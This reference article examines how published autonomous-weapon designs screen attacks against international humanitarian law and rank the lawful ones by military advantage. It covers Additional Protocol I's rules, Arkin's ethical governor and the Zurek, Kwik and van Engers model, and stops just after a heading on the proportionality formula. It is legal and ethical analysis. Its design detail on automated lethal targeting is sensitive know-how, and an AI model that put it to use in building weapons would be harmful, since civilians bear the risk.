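# Legal screening and advantage ranking in autonomous weapon targeting

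## The targeting decision and the legal rules it must meet

In some published designs, an autonomous weapon chooses among possible attacks in two steps, legal screening and advantage ranking. It first removes every attack that fails a test of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight, including whom and what they may attack. It then picks the remaining attack with the highest expected military advantage, meaning the concrete and direct military gain anticipated from the attack.

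An option is a possible attack, defined by its target, weapon, timing and method of delivery. Two attacks on the same building at different hours are therefore separate options, and one may be lawful while the other is not. Legal screening leaves a permitted set of options, which may be empty, and advantage ranking orders that set from the highest expected advantage to the lowest. The designs are academic and legal models. How well they fit the law depends on the kinds of rules it contains, since some rules concern an attack taken by itself while others depend on what else the attacker could have done.

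### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), but the working definitions are similar. They describe a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and develops IHL, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how this works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors respond to the surroundings, and it strikes when something matches a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Such weapons do not need artificial intelligence. Mines fit the definition,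 and air-defence systems that fit it generally run on simple rule-based software, as the ICRC notes elsewhere.

A decision-support system is software that proposes, scores or ranks targets or attacks for a person who makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare these systems with autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons act only when forces carry out a mission, whereas support software can also influence several earlier stages. A misidentification by an autonomous weapon can lead immediately to a strike, but one by support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can be unclear in practice, and that a person who relies too heavily on the software may end up passively approving its recommendations.

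A program that screens and ranks attacks is decision support if it shows its results to an officer, but the same program is part of an autonomous weapon if it triggers the weapon's release with no person in between.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces usually decide on an attack in several stages. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) describes the six-step procedure in the alliance's 2008 doctrine. Before the first step, NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets, such as an enemy's transport or electric power. That approval does not make everything in a set lawful to attack. The steps are as follows, though staff often work on several at once and return to earlier ones as circumstances change.

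1. **Goals.** Staff translate the commander's goals into effects they want to achieve. Distinction, the rule that separates military targets from civilians, already applies: staff may plan to "destroy" or "neutralise" only military targets, while an effect such as "inform" can concern civilians too.
2. **Target analysis.** Staff work out which targets would serve the goals, check the intelligence behind each one and confirm that the law permits an attack on it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They then seek approval for the targets and put them in order of priority.
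3. **Capability analysis.** Staff compare the available means, including non-violent ones. They reject any means whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and may discard one if another would do less harm. The means that survive go to the commander as choices.
4. **Assignment.** The commander matches means to targets and passes on any restrictions that the earlier steps produced. These can be strict or lenient, depending on how far the commander trusts the unit to comply.
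5. **Execution.** The unit repeats the first four steps in finer detail and carries out the attack. Precautions continue, including the duty to cancel.
6. **Assessment.** Staff judge whether the attack had the desired effect. A second attack requires them to go through the earlier considerations again.

NATO's staff screen targets, rank them at the end of step 2, and screen again in step 3, when they mainly examine proportionality, because the expected harm depends on the weapon as well as the target. The machine designs can screen once and then rank because each option already combines a target with a weapon. They also move work later in the cycle, since an autonomous weapon that chose among attacks during a mission would do in step 5 much of what people do in steps 2 to 4.

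Roorda focuses on the point after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. A sniper reaches it when pulling the trigger, but for a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires on its own, it comes at launch, perhaps well before any shot. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary. The ICRC takes the related view that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so people must assess every possible strike by then. It acknowledges that others define the beginning and end of an attack differently.

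### The rules of Additional Protocol I

Most of the legal tests come from Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The ICRC publishes the treaty's text as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977).

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. It must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances ruling at the time. Because the second condition depends on current circumstances, an object's status can change. In the ICRC's example,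 a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front can be a military objective only for as long as the army uses it that way. A tank's status is far more stable because it is military by nature.

Separate provisions apply to people. Combatants may be attacked unless they are *hors de combat*. Under Article 41, this means they are in enemy hands, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

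Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Article 52(3) presumes, in cases of doubt, that the enemy is not using objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, for military action. This presumption does not extend to every unidentified object.

Some rules apply to the weapon itself. Article 35(2) prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Article 51(4) prohibits attacks with means that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Article 36 requires each party developing or acquiring a new weapon to review whether it is lawful.

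The proportionality rule is in Article 51(5)(b), which forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Incidental harm is death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects, when they are not themselves the target. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) uses the same formula to require those who plan or decide upon an attack to refrain from launching it if the expected harm would be excessive. Under both provisions, the test is what the attacker could expect beforehand.

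The Protocol gives no unit for measuring harm or advantage and no figure for "excessive", but its wording does set limits. According to the ICRC, the harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, such as those of damage to a city's infrastructure, however distant in time or place. The advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes speculative gains. There is a long-running dispute over how much of an operation to count when assessing advantage. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that the advantage is that of the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those on individual radars within one operation against an air-defence system, provided that the whole is a finite event. On this view, a machine that scored each radar strike would need information about the surrounding operation.

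Article 57 contains the precautions in attack. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Three further duties matter most for a machine that has a choice of attacks:

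- Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, so as to avoid incidental harm and in any event to minimise it.
- Article 57(3) applies where an attacker can choose between several military objectives "for obtaining a similar military advantage". The attacker must select the one whose attack endangers civilian lives and civilian objects least.
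- Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the incidental harm would be excessive.

The ICRC takes "feasible" precautions to mean those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances ruling at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. One party's declaration, which WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency) reproduces in its treaty database, also refers to the information and means available at the time. Despite agreement on the definition, the ICRC's casebook describes the question of which precautions are feasible as controversial in many cases.

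A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo described precaution as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until an attack is carried out, and sometimes through it (IIHL, 2021). The speaker said the obligation falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only to commanders above a given level, but the speaker saw no basis for that in the text.

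### States outside the Protocol

The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports 175 ratifications of the treaty as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law, still binds all six countries.

According to the ICRC, customary law covers nearly all the rules described above. Its Customary IHL Study, a numbered list of customary rules, contains corresponding rules on distinction, proportionality, each of the precautions, and the bans on indiscriminate weapons and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The study is the ICRC's own assessment of what states do and accept as law, so a government outside the treaty may dispute the study's wording of a particular rule.

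The rule on doubt is the main exception. The ICRC attributes the presumptions of civilian status to the Protocol and describes the general duty more loosely, as an assessment of whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. Software for a party to the Protocol would have to be set to treat a person whose status is unresolved as a civilian. A state outside the Protocol might argue for a threshold of evidence instead, and the lawfulness of an attack would then depend largely on the threshold chosen.

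### Tests of one option and tests against the alternatives

Distinction, the weapon bans and proportionality are each applied to one option at a time, and each gives a yes-or-no answer that stays the same whether the attacker has one option or fifty. This holds even for proportionality, which involves weighing, because the two things weighed are features of the same attack.

Minimisation and the choice between objectives, by contrast, depend on what other attacks are feasible. Suppose an enemy army's supply depot stands beside a civilian workshop. Option A is to attack the depot by day, when people are in the workshop. Option B is to attack it at night, when the workshop is empty. Both offer the same military advantage, and the harm expected from A, though real, is not excessive. Taken alone, A passes every test. But if B is feasible, choosing A breaches Article 57(2)(a)(ii), because the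 attacker could have avoided the harm by changing the hour. If a night attack stops being feasible, A becomes lawful again. If there is also an option C, an attack on a second depot that is far from any civilians and offers about the same advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose C.

| Rule | Protocol article | ICRC customary rule | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 52(2) | 1, 7, 8 | The option alone |
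| Doubt about status | 50(1), 52(3) | 6, 10 (assessment of indicators) | The option alone |
| Weapon bans | 35(2), 51(4) | 11–13, 70, 71 | The option alone |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14, 18 | The option alone |
| Minimising incidental harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | The other feasible means and methods |
| Choice between objectives | 57(3) | 21 | The other objectives with similar advantage |
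| Cancelling or suspending | 57(2)(b) | 19 | The option alone, tested again as facts change |

A program that examines options one at a time cannot apply the two comparative rules. Advantage ranking does not make up for this, because it would put the day attack first if that attack offered even slightly more advantage than the night attack. The designer has to add a step that compares all the options, and has to decide how much advantage an attacker must give up to spare civilians.

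An autonomous weapon's program can compare only the attacks that weapon can make, but the legal comparison also covers the other options available to the commander. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If another weapon, perhaps a non-autonomous one, would have let a person intervene before the strike, the attacker may have to use it instead. Part of the legal comparison therefore has to happen before anyone activates the autonomous weapon.

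The duty to cancel an attack has a different gap, because the appearance of a less harmful alternative is not a ground for cancellation under Article 57(2)(b). The grounds listed there all come from tests of a single option. The duty of constant care still applies, however.

Military advantage appears in three places in these rules. It is part of the definition of a military objective, attackers must weigh incidental harm against it, and it determines which objectives are similar enough for Article 57(3) to apply. The Protocol does not require an attacker to choose the option with the greatest military advantage. Advantage ranking is a military preference that designers add to the legal tests, and it is lawful only to the extent that the comparative rules allow it.

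### Who or what may apply the tests

Much of the disagreement over these designs comes from two readings of IHL that Boulanin and colleagues identify. If the law regulates only effects, armed forces may use any combination of people and machines that keeps the effects lawful. If it also requires human evaluation, it rules out some combinations however well they perform. The wording of Article 57 gives some support to each reading, because Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", while Articles 57(2)(b) and 57(3) specify no addressee.

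One view is that engineers can build the law into the weapon, so that it applies the legal tests to each attack. A second, which Roorda defends, is that the law governs the human decision to use a weapon, and that commanders comply by setting limits in advance on the weapon's targets, area and time of operation. The third, held by the ICRC, is that people must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful and may not delegate that judgement to a machine process.

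## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor: law as a veto inside the weapon

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an early and detailed version of the idea that engineers can build the law into a weapon. Between 2006 and 2009 he and his students designed the ethical governor, software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and blocks any attack that breaks a rule in its memory. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. Arkin's governor does legal screening but no advantage ranking, because it checks each proposed attack separately and does not compare targets by the military gain they offer.

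The US Army Research Office paid for the work. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that Arkin proposed it in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Pentagon grants. The project began with an opinion survey. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 56% of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked technology and robots, so the figures do not measure public opinion, but they suggest that the objection was not simply a dislike of machines.

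### Why a robot might do better than soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin claims only that robots could behave better than soldiers do, not that they would behave perfectly. His main evidence is a 2006 US military survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment.

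A robot has no fear or anger and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin adds that a robot need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information from more sources, and he suggests that a robot in a mixed unit could report violations by the soldiers around it.

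The survey supports only the human half of this comparison. It mostly records abuse of civilians at close quarters, which is little evidence of how often soldiers attack unlawful targets. The point about self-preservation is stronger, since it requires no advance in machine intelligence. But a drone crew is also out of danger and can also wait. In partial answer, Arkin cites press reports of abuses in drone operations and worries that killing from a distance numbs the people who do it. His points about sensors and information are forecasts.

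### How the governor works

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) defines the governor formally. Let *P* be the set of all responses the robot could make in a situation, and let ρ be the response its controller proposes. Some of the lethal responses in *P* are unethical, and the robot may never carry them out. If ρ is one of these, the governor replaces it either with the null response, ø, so that the robot does not fire, or with another response that the rules permit. In both cases, it notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for a different course, and warns the operator which rule the attack would have broken. Whether doing nothing is always the right fallback is disputed.

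The governor sorts responses with the help of constraints. Each constraint is a record that contains a logical condition, a plain-language explanation, the source of the rule and a switch that makes it active or inactive for a mission. There are two types:

- Prohibitions rule out an attack. They come from the law of war or from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and where they may use force.
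- Obligations require an attack. They come only from the rules of engagement, so a person must have written them.

The governor permits a lethal response only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it, so a single prohibition overrides any number of obligations. IHL itself never obliges anyone to attack. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that mission orders should state exactly what the robot must attack, rather than let it attack anything the law doesn't prohibit, partly because explicit orders make it easier to assign responsibility afterwards.

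Arkin built a prototype of the governor in 2009 with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. Each time the controller proposes a lethal response, the prototype converts the robot's sensor and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". It then works through these steps:

1. It confirms that lethal force is authorised, that military necessity exists and that someone has accepted responsibility.
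2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the target is off limits, though the robot may try to find out more.
3. It tests every active prohibition. If one applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it changes the person's status to non-combatant and alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. It tests the obligations. If none applies, the robot continues its mission without firing.
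5. It searches for a way to carry out the attack that keeps collateral damage, the project's term for incidental harm, within an acceptable limit.

In the 2009 version, the main procedure went straight from step 5 to the attack, although the search could separately report a failure and stop the attack. The later version by Arkin and colleagues adds an explicit branch that prevents the robot from attacking if it cannot achieve proportionality.

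### What the governor optimises, and in what order

Arkin and colleagues describe the search as maximising the likelihood of neutralising the target while minimising collateral damage. These aims can conflict, and the prototype puts effectiveness first.

The search starts with the weapon that is most effective against the target. It considers every position from which that weapon would neutralise the target and discards those that would violate a prohibition. Of the rest, it keeps the position with the least expected "carnage", an estimate that covers damage to structures and casualties of all kinds. If that estimate is within a limit, the search ends and the robot may fire. Otherwise the search repeats with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

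The procedure thus uses expected harm to choose between positions, but not between weapons once one of them has passed. If the most effective weapon would probably kill one bystander even from its best position, and the limit allows this, the procedure never considers a slightly less effective weapon that would kill nobody. It can therefore breach the duty in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) to minimise incidental harm. It also falls short of the moral principle that Arkin and colleagues cite in its support, Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths and not merely tolerate them. A designer could fix this by having the procedure check every weapon before choosing one. The designer would then have to decide how much effectiveness to give up for a given reduction in harm, a decision the prototype does not require.

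The carnage estimate also differs from the legal test. It includes combatants and friendly troops, whom the proportionality rule leaves out.

The limit on harm depends on the target's "military necessity", which the prototype grades from 1 to 5. At level 1, the governor permits an attack only if it predicts no collateral damage. Level 2 allows up to low damage, levels 3 and 4 up to medium, and level 5 up to high. The researchers invented these values for the demonstration, but because level 5 allows every category of harm, the proportionality step can never stop an attack on the most important targets, and the law contains no such exception.

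This grade is the closest the governor comes to measuring military advantage. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin says that a human assigns it, rather than the software. The governor uses the grade only to set a ceiling on harm, unlike the later model by Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, which ranks lawful attacks by advantage. Because the governor examines one target at a time, it cannot apply the rule in Article 57(3) on choosing between objectives.

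### The simulated missions

The researchers tested the prototype in MissionLab, their own simulator for robot missions. In two of the scenarios, an unmanned aircraft flew a set route through two zones where its orders allowed attacks. They set its controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In the first scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The researchers based it loosely on an incident reported in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocked the attack under a rule the researchers had written for such a case, and reported which constraint had applied. Translating the law into a logical condition had changed it, however. The rule's description refers to a ban on attacking cultural property, but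 its condition forbids attacking any target *near* such property, even if the attack would leave the property untouched. This mistake makes the governor more cautious, but it would be just as easy to make a mistake that left it less cautious than the law requires.

In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack as a whole, and the mission orders included an obligation to engage convoys. The search rejected positions from which the attack would damage the hospital, because a prohibition applied. It also rejected positions from which the attack would damage the apartment building, because the convoy was not important enough to justify that much harm. It found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor permitted the attack because the convoy's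 grade allowed limited harm.

The search covered weapons, firing patterns and positions, but not timing, so it excluded waiting for the taxi to leave, which may be a feasible precaution.

Both scenarios assumed that targets were correctly identified. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the technology of the time could not, in most situations, identify targets accurately with a reliable measure of uncertainty. The simulation also supplied the target's importance, the effects of each weapon and the locations of protected buildings. The tests show that the program applied its rules as intended to facts its designers had provided, but not how it would perform with wrong facts. If the robot mistook a column of refugees for an enemy convoy, the governor would find an obligation to attack and might well find no prohibition.

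Another component, the ethical adaptor, acts only after such an error has occurred, to prevent a repetition. It compares the harm an attack caused with the harm the governor predicted, and adds any significant excess to a variable called "guilt", which cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing. As the variable passes a series of thresholds, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The researchers set the weights arbitrarily, and an important mission reduces the amount each error adds. In one simulation, the adaptor acted only after ground forces reported two dead civilians.

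### The responsibility advisor and the override

The responsibility advisor is a program the operator must go through before a mission. It checks the operator's identity and training, then displays each obligation in plain language with relevant past cases. The operator accepts the obligations one at a time, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

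In a feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user. The advisor displayed the right rules for the cemetery mission and for a second case, drawn from video of a helicopter crew instructed to kill a wounded man. Arkin and colleagues did not yet know whether such advice makes people follow the law more closely.

The operator can also override the governor during the mission. One person can stop an attack immediately, but two people must agree to order an attack that the governor has blocked, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. They first have to read and acknowledge each constraint they would violate, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, the designers class the machine as an extension of the soldier, who carries full responsibility, rather than as an autonomous robot.

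Arkin, Wagner and Duncan take the case for this option from Walzer, who accepts that leaders might break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". But Arkin and his colleagues generally recommend against using the override to permit an attack, and suggest that designers might be wise to leave this option out so that the system could err only by not firing.

The governor's override logic has a flaw if taken literally. The override reverses the governor's decision, so the weapon can fire if either the governor permits it or the override is on, but not both. An operator stops a permitted attack by switching the override on. If the governor then withdrew permission while the override was still on, the weapon could fire. A working system would need a separate stop command that always took priority.

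### Objections and Arkin's replies

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because someone must be responsible for any war crime, and blaming a commander for what the machine did would be unjust. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan reply that the advisor makes responsibility explicit at every stage. This establishes who accepted responsibility, but it does not answer Sparrow's objection about fairness, because a signature does not make it fair to blame someone for an error they could not have foreseen.

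Arkin and his co-authors give a more specific reply to another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, who holds that operators cannot be held responsible for machines that learn, because they cannot predict what such machines will do. They keep opaque machine learning out of the ethical components, which use written rules that people can inspect, and they allow no learned changes to those rules during a mission. This answers Matthias's objection for the governor, but not for the target-identification software on which the governor depends.

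Identification was also the step that critics doubted most. Some doubted that a robot could ever have the common sense and awareness of its surroundings needed to tell combatants from civilians. Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would lack the human qualities that help restrain the killing of civilians. Arkin (2013), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, calls a ban premature and suggests there may even be a moral duty to develop the technology further, since it might reduce casualties.

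Arkin also narrows his claim. He told Weng that nobody can yet capture all the laws of war in software, and that robots should work only in confined situations such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He said they should be used in high-intensity war between states, not in counter-insurgency. These limits make the identification problem easier, but they weaken his original argument, because his most detailed evidence of soldiers' misconduct comes from the American counter-insurgency in Iraq.

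Critics divide proportionality into an easy problem, choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the damage, and a hard one, deciding whether the attack is worth its expected harm. The governor automates much of the easy problem. For the hard one, it relies on a grade assigned by a person and a table written by a person, so it applies a human judgement made before the attack.

### What became of the work

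The project ended around 2010. Arkin told Weng that he had built the prototype to prove a concept and never intended it for use in the field, though he hoped others might use its ideas. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon, and that he did not know whether it planned to use his work.

Arkin's laboratory later adapted the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, and the loss of expression can strain relations with a caregiver. In the new version, a robot uses rules from occupational therapy guides instead of the law of war, and intervenes when the patient or caregiver starts shouting or walks out. By 2017 the researchers were testing it with volunteers aged 50 or older, but not yet with patients.

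## The Zurek, Kwik and van Engers model: legal tests, then a ranking by military advantage

Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers developed a model that starts with a list of options, screens them all and ranks those that remain by military advantage, whereas Arkin's governor checks one proposed attack at a time. Zurek is at the T.M.C. Asser Institute in The Hague. Kwik works in law and van Engers in informatics, both at the University of Amsterdam.

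The model has two versions. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers presented the first, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, at a workshop in 2022. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Zurek, Kwik and van Engers rewrote the formulas and added a module for distinction. Both papers describe a hypothetical system without specifying what kind of weapon might use it. The three researchers think armed forces may be developing something similar, but expect any such work to be secret, so they have nothing to compare their design with.

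### The authors' reasons for the design

Kwik and colleagues wanted to show that, purely as a matter of programming, a designer could translate the rules of distinction and proportionality into tests. Many writers hold that software can never apply these rules, because both involve subjective judgements. The researchers used the targeting cycle as their template because they thought the debate about AI weapons had paid too little attention to how commanders choose targets, and because armed forces already apply the law at set points in the cycle.

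A user can adopt only part of the system. A smart missile might run only the proportionality test, while a planning aid might only sort targets and estimate harm. Zurek and colleagues let the military judge which tasks to delegate. They say the commander remains legally responsible in every case, and has to know how reliable the device is, roughly how it will behave in the field and how well it resists enemy countermeasures.

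The legal tests use explicit written rules because the assessment stage of the targeting cycle requires someone to establish why an attack happened, which is hard if a neural network made the legal decision. The parts that recognise, predict and score may use machine learning, since battlefields are too varied and change too fast for hand-written rules alone.

Zurek and colleagues accept less transparency in the scoring because human commanders cannot fully explain their own weights. Every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but commanders might disagree about whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians in it. If the enemy's high command met in either building, reasonable commanders could differ on whether to attack. The law allows for this because its test is the value a reasonable attacker would place on the gain and the harm.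 A commander has to state both and defend the balance, but does not have to give a weight for each injured civilian.

This comparison is only partly convincing. A commander who cannot state exact weights can still answer questions about a case, whereas a trained scoring function may provide only a number. The split also provides transparency where it is least needed. The legal tests are easy to inspect because they are short calculations, but the disputed judgements are in the scores those tests use. Zurek and colleagues largely concede this second point, calling the scoring the main technical and moral challenge and the most controversial part of their approach.

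### How the model finds and scores options

The part that prepares the data, which the authors call the cognitive part, works in five steps:

1. It lists the attacks available, using intelligence and the general state of operations. The authors offer no method for this and assume that engineers can build one.
2. It removes options aimed at people or objects that the law protects, such as civilian infrastructure or soldiers who are *hors de combat*. The authors assume this filter too. They expect software to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft in the near future, but regard recognising a civilian's direct participation in hostilities as much harder.
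3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining option and the probability of each result.
4. It scores every result for military advantage and for its effect on civilians.
5. It averages those scores to give each option an expected score.

The scores are based on what Zurek and colleagues call values, which are abstract standards for judging actions. The model uses a number to express how far an action satisfies each value. Many earlier computer models of reasoning with values recorded only whether an action promoted or demoted each one, and some also ranked the values in a fixed order. Zurek and colleagues use degrees and no fixed order because the law compares amounts of harm and advantage and does not always put one above the other.

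The two main values are military advantage and "Civilians", which covers civilians' lives, health, well-being, possessions and infrastructure. A high "Civilians" score means little harm. Each main value combines narrower ones, such as ground gained or enemy activity disrupted. The list of narrower values and the method of combining them come from *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and colleagues, 2022), which presents a weighting model for decision-support systems.

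A scoring function turns a predicted result into a number. Engineers could write it as a formula that takes in details such as the weapon and the numbers of soldiers and civilians. Or people could score many imagined results by hand and use them to train a regression model that estimates scores for new ones. Kwik and colleagues considered only the second method. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers point out that people influence the scores either way, by writing the formula or labelling the examples, but leave open whether such indirect influence amounts to human control. A later section covers the dispute over whether military advantage can be scored at all.

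The expected score of an option *d* on a value *z*, in a situation *s*, is:

ev(*z*, *d*) = Σ Pr(*r* | *s*, *d*) × v(*z*, *r*)

Here *r* is a possible result, Pr(*r* | *s*, *d*) is its probability if the weapon carries out *d* in situation *s*, and v(*z*, *r*) is its score on the value. An attack with an 80% chance of an advantage of 10 and a 20% chance of no advantage therefore has an expected advantage of 8.

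The sum includes only results with a reasonable chance of occurring, meaning those whose probability exceeds a cut-off, *t*. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers give no figure for *t*, but say that a designer could leave out extremely unlikely results if the calculation would otherwise take too long.

### The five tests and the ranking

The model's second part, the reasoning part, applies five tests. The Article 57(3) test compares options with similar military advantage and rejects the more harmful ones. The proportionality test rejects options whose harm is too high for their advantage, where the coefficient *p* sets the limit. The minimisation test identifies the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. The goals test removes options that fall below the commander's thresholds, and the treaty test removes options with a forbidden feature, such as a banned munition.

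| Test | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(3) | If two options have similar advantage, select the one with less harm | Reject an option if another has equal advantage and a better civilian score |
| Proportionality | Harm ÷ advantage ≤ *p* | Advantage ≤ *p* × civilian score |
| Minimisation | Select the option whose harm ÷ advantage is lower than that of every other | Keep any option whose advantage × civilian score is at least as high as that of every other |
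| Commander's goals | Relevant scores must be above their thresholds | Every score must be at or above its threshold |
| Treaty bans | A logic-based check of treaty requirements | No feature of the option may be on a forbidden list |

The two minimisation tests have the same aim, though they look different. Zurek and colleagues define the civilian score as inversely proportional to harm, so multiplying advantage by that score amounts to dividing advantage by harm. The option with the highest product therefore has the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

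The Protocol requires attackers to minimise harm but does not mention a ratio. Kwik and colleagues derive one from the word "feasible". They argue that if a precaution would sacrifice too much military advantage, a commander may choose an option that better balances humanitarian and military considerations. They also say that a weapon can skip both the minimisation and proportionality tests where no civilians could be harmed.

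The goals test is a military test, not a legal one. It stops the weapon from carrying out an attack whose gain would be negligible, even if the attack is lawful. A commander can also use it to protect civilians, since the thresholds may include a minimum civilian score.

The treaty test is a last safeguard. Kwik and colleagues expect legal reviewers to reject unlawful weapons long before anyone plans an attack with them, but they want the software to be able to block the weapon's use if reviewers miss one. Zurek and colleagues intend the module to also cover conditional rules, which allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. A list of forbidden features can express such a rule only if the features also describe the circumstances.

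An option must pass all five tests to enter the permitted set. If one option remains, the model selects it. If none remains, no available attack satisfies both the commander's goals and the law. The papers do not specify what the weapon should do in that case. If several remain, the model ranks them by military advantage, on the assumption that commanders want the greatest military benefit that the law allows.

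The steps above apply at a single moment, but Zurek, Kwik and van Engers intend the system to run continuously and reconsider its choice as new information arrives. This is one reason they kept the tests simple. Other researchers have built systems that weigh arguments for and against an action, but those generally need much more computation.

### What the authors have tested

Kwik and colleagues proposed verifying the two parts differently. Engineers would measure the statistical accuracy of the sensors, predictions and scores separately for each task. The reasoning part would need formal and legal checks of its tests, along with experiments on the software that runs them.

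At JURIX, a conference on law and computing, Zurek, Mohajeriparizi, Kwik and colleagues (2022) presented *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?*, which reports an experimental verification of a system that controls a device's compliance with IHL. The experiment gives the design limited support. Zurek and colleagues wrote in 2023 that experiments had verified "some" of their tests, and they still listed an experimental study of the scoring functions as future work. Running the tests in software can show that a program applies its rules consistently to the scores it receives, but not that the scores are right or that the rules match the law.

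Mohajeri Parizi, a member of the team, has written about why it is difficult to make a model match the law. His *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* (2024) includes a model of autonomous devices under IHL, with a scenario and results. The introduction, which is about digital infrastructure in general, warns that norms come from several sources, need interpretation before anyone can encode them, and may conflict. He thinks building compliance into a system works when the norms are simple, but that more complex systems also need continuing governance. The targeting model fixes one interpretation of each rule in a formula, so it has the same problem of interpretation wherever lawyers disagree about the rule.

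### The proportionality formula as printed

The checks from here on are this reference's own analysis, not findings by the model's authors, who give no numerical example.

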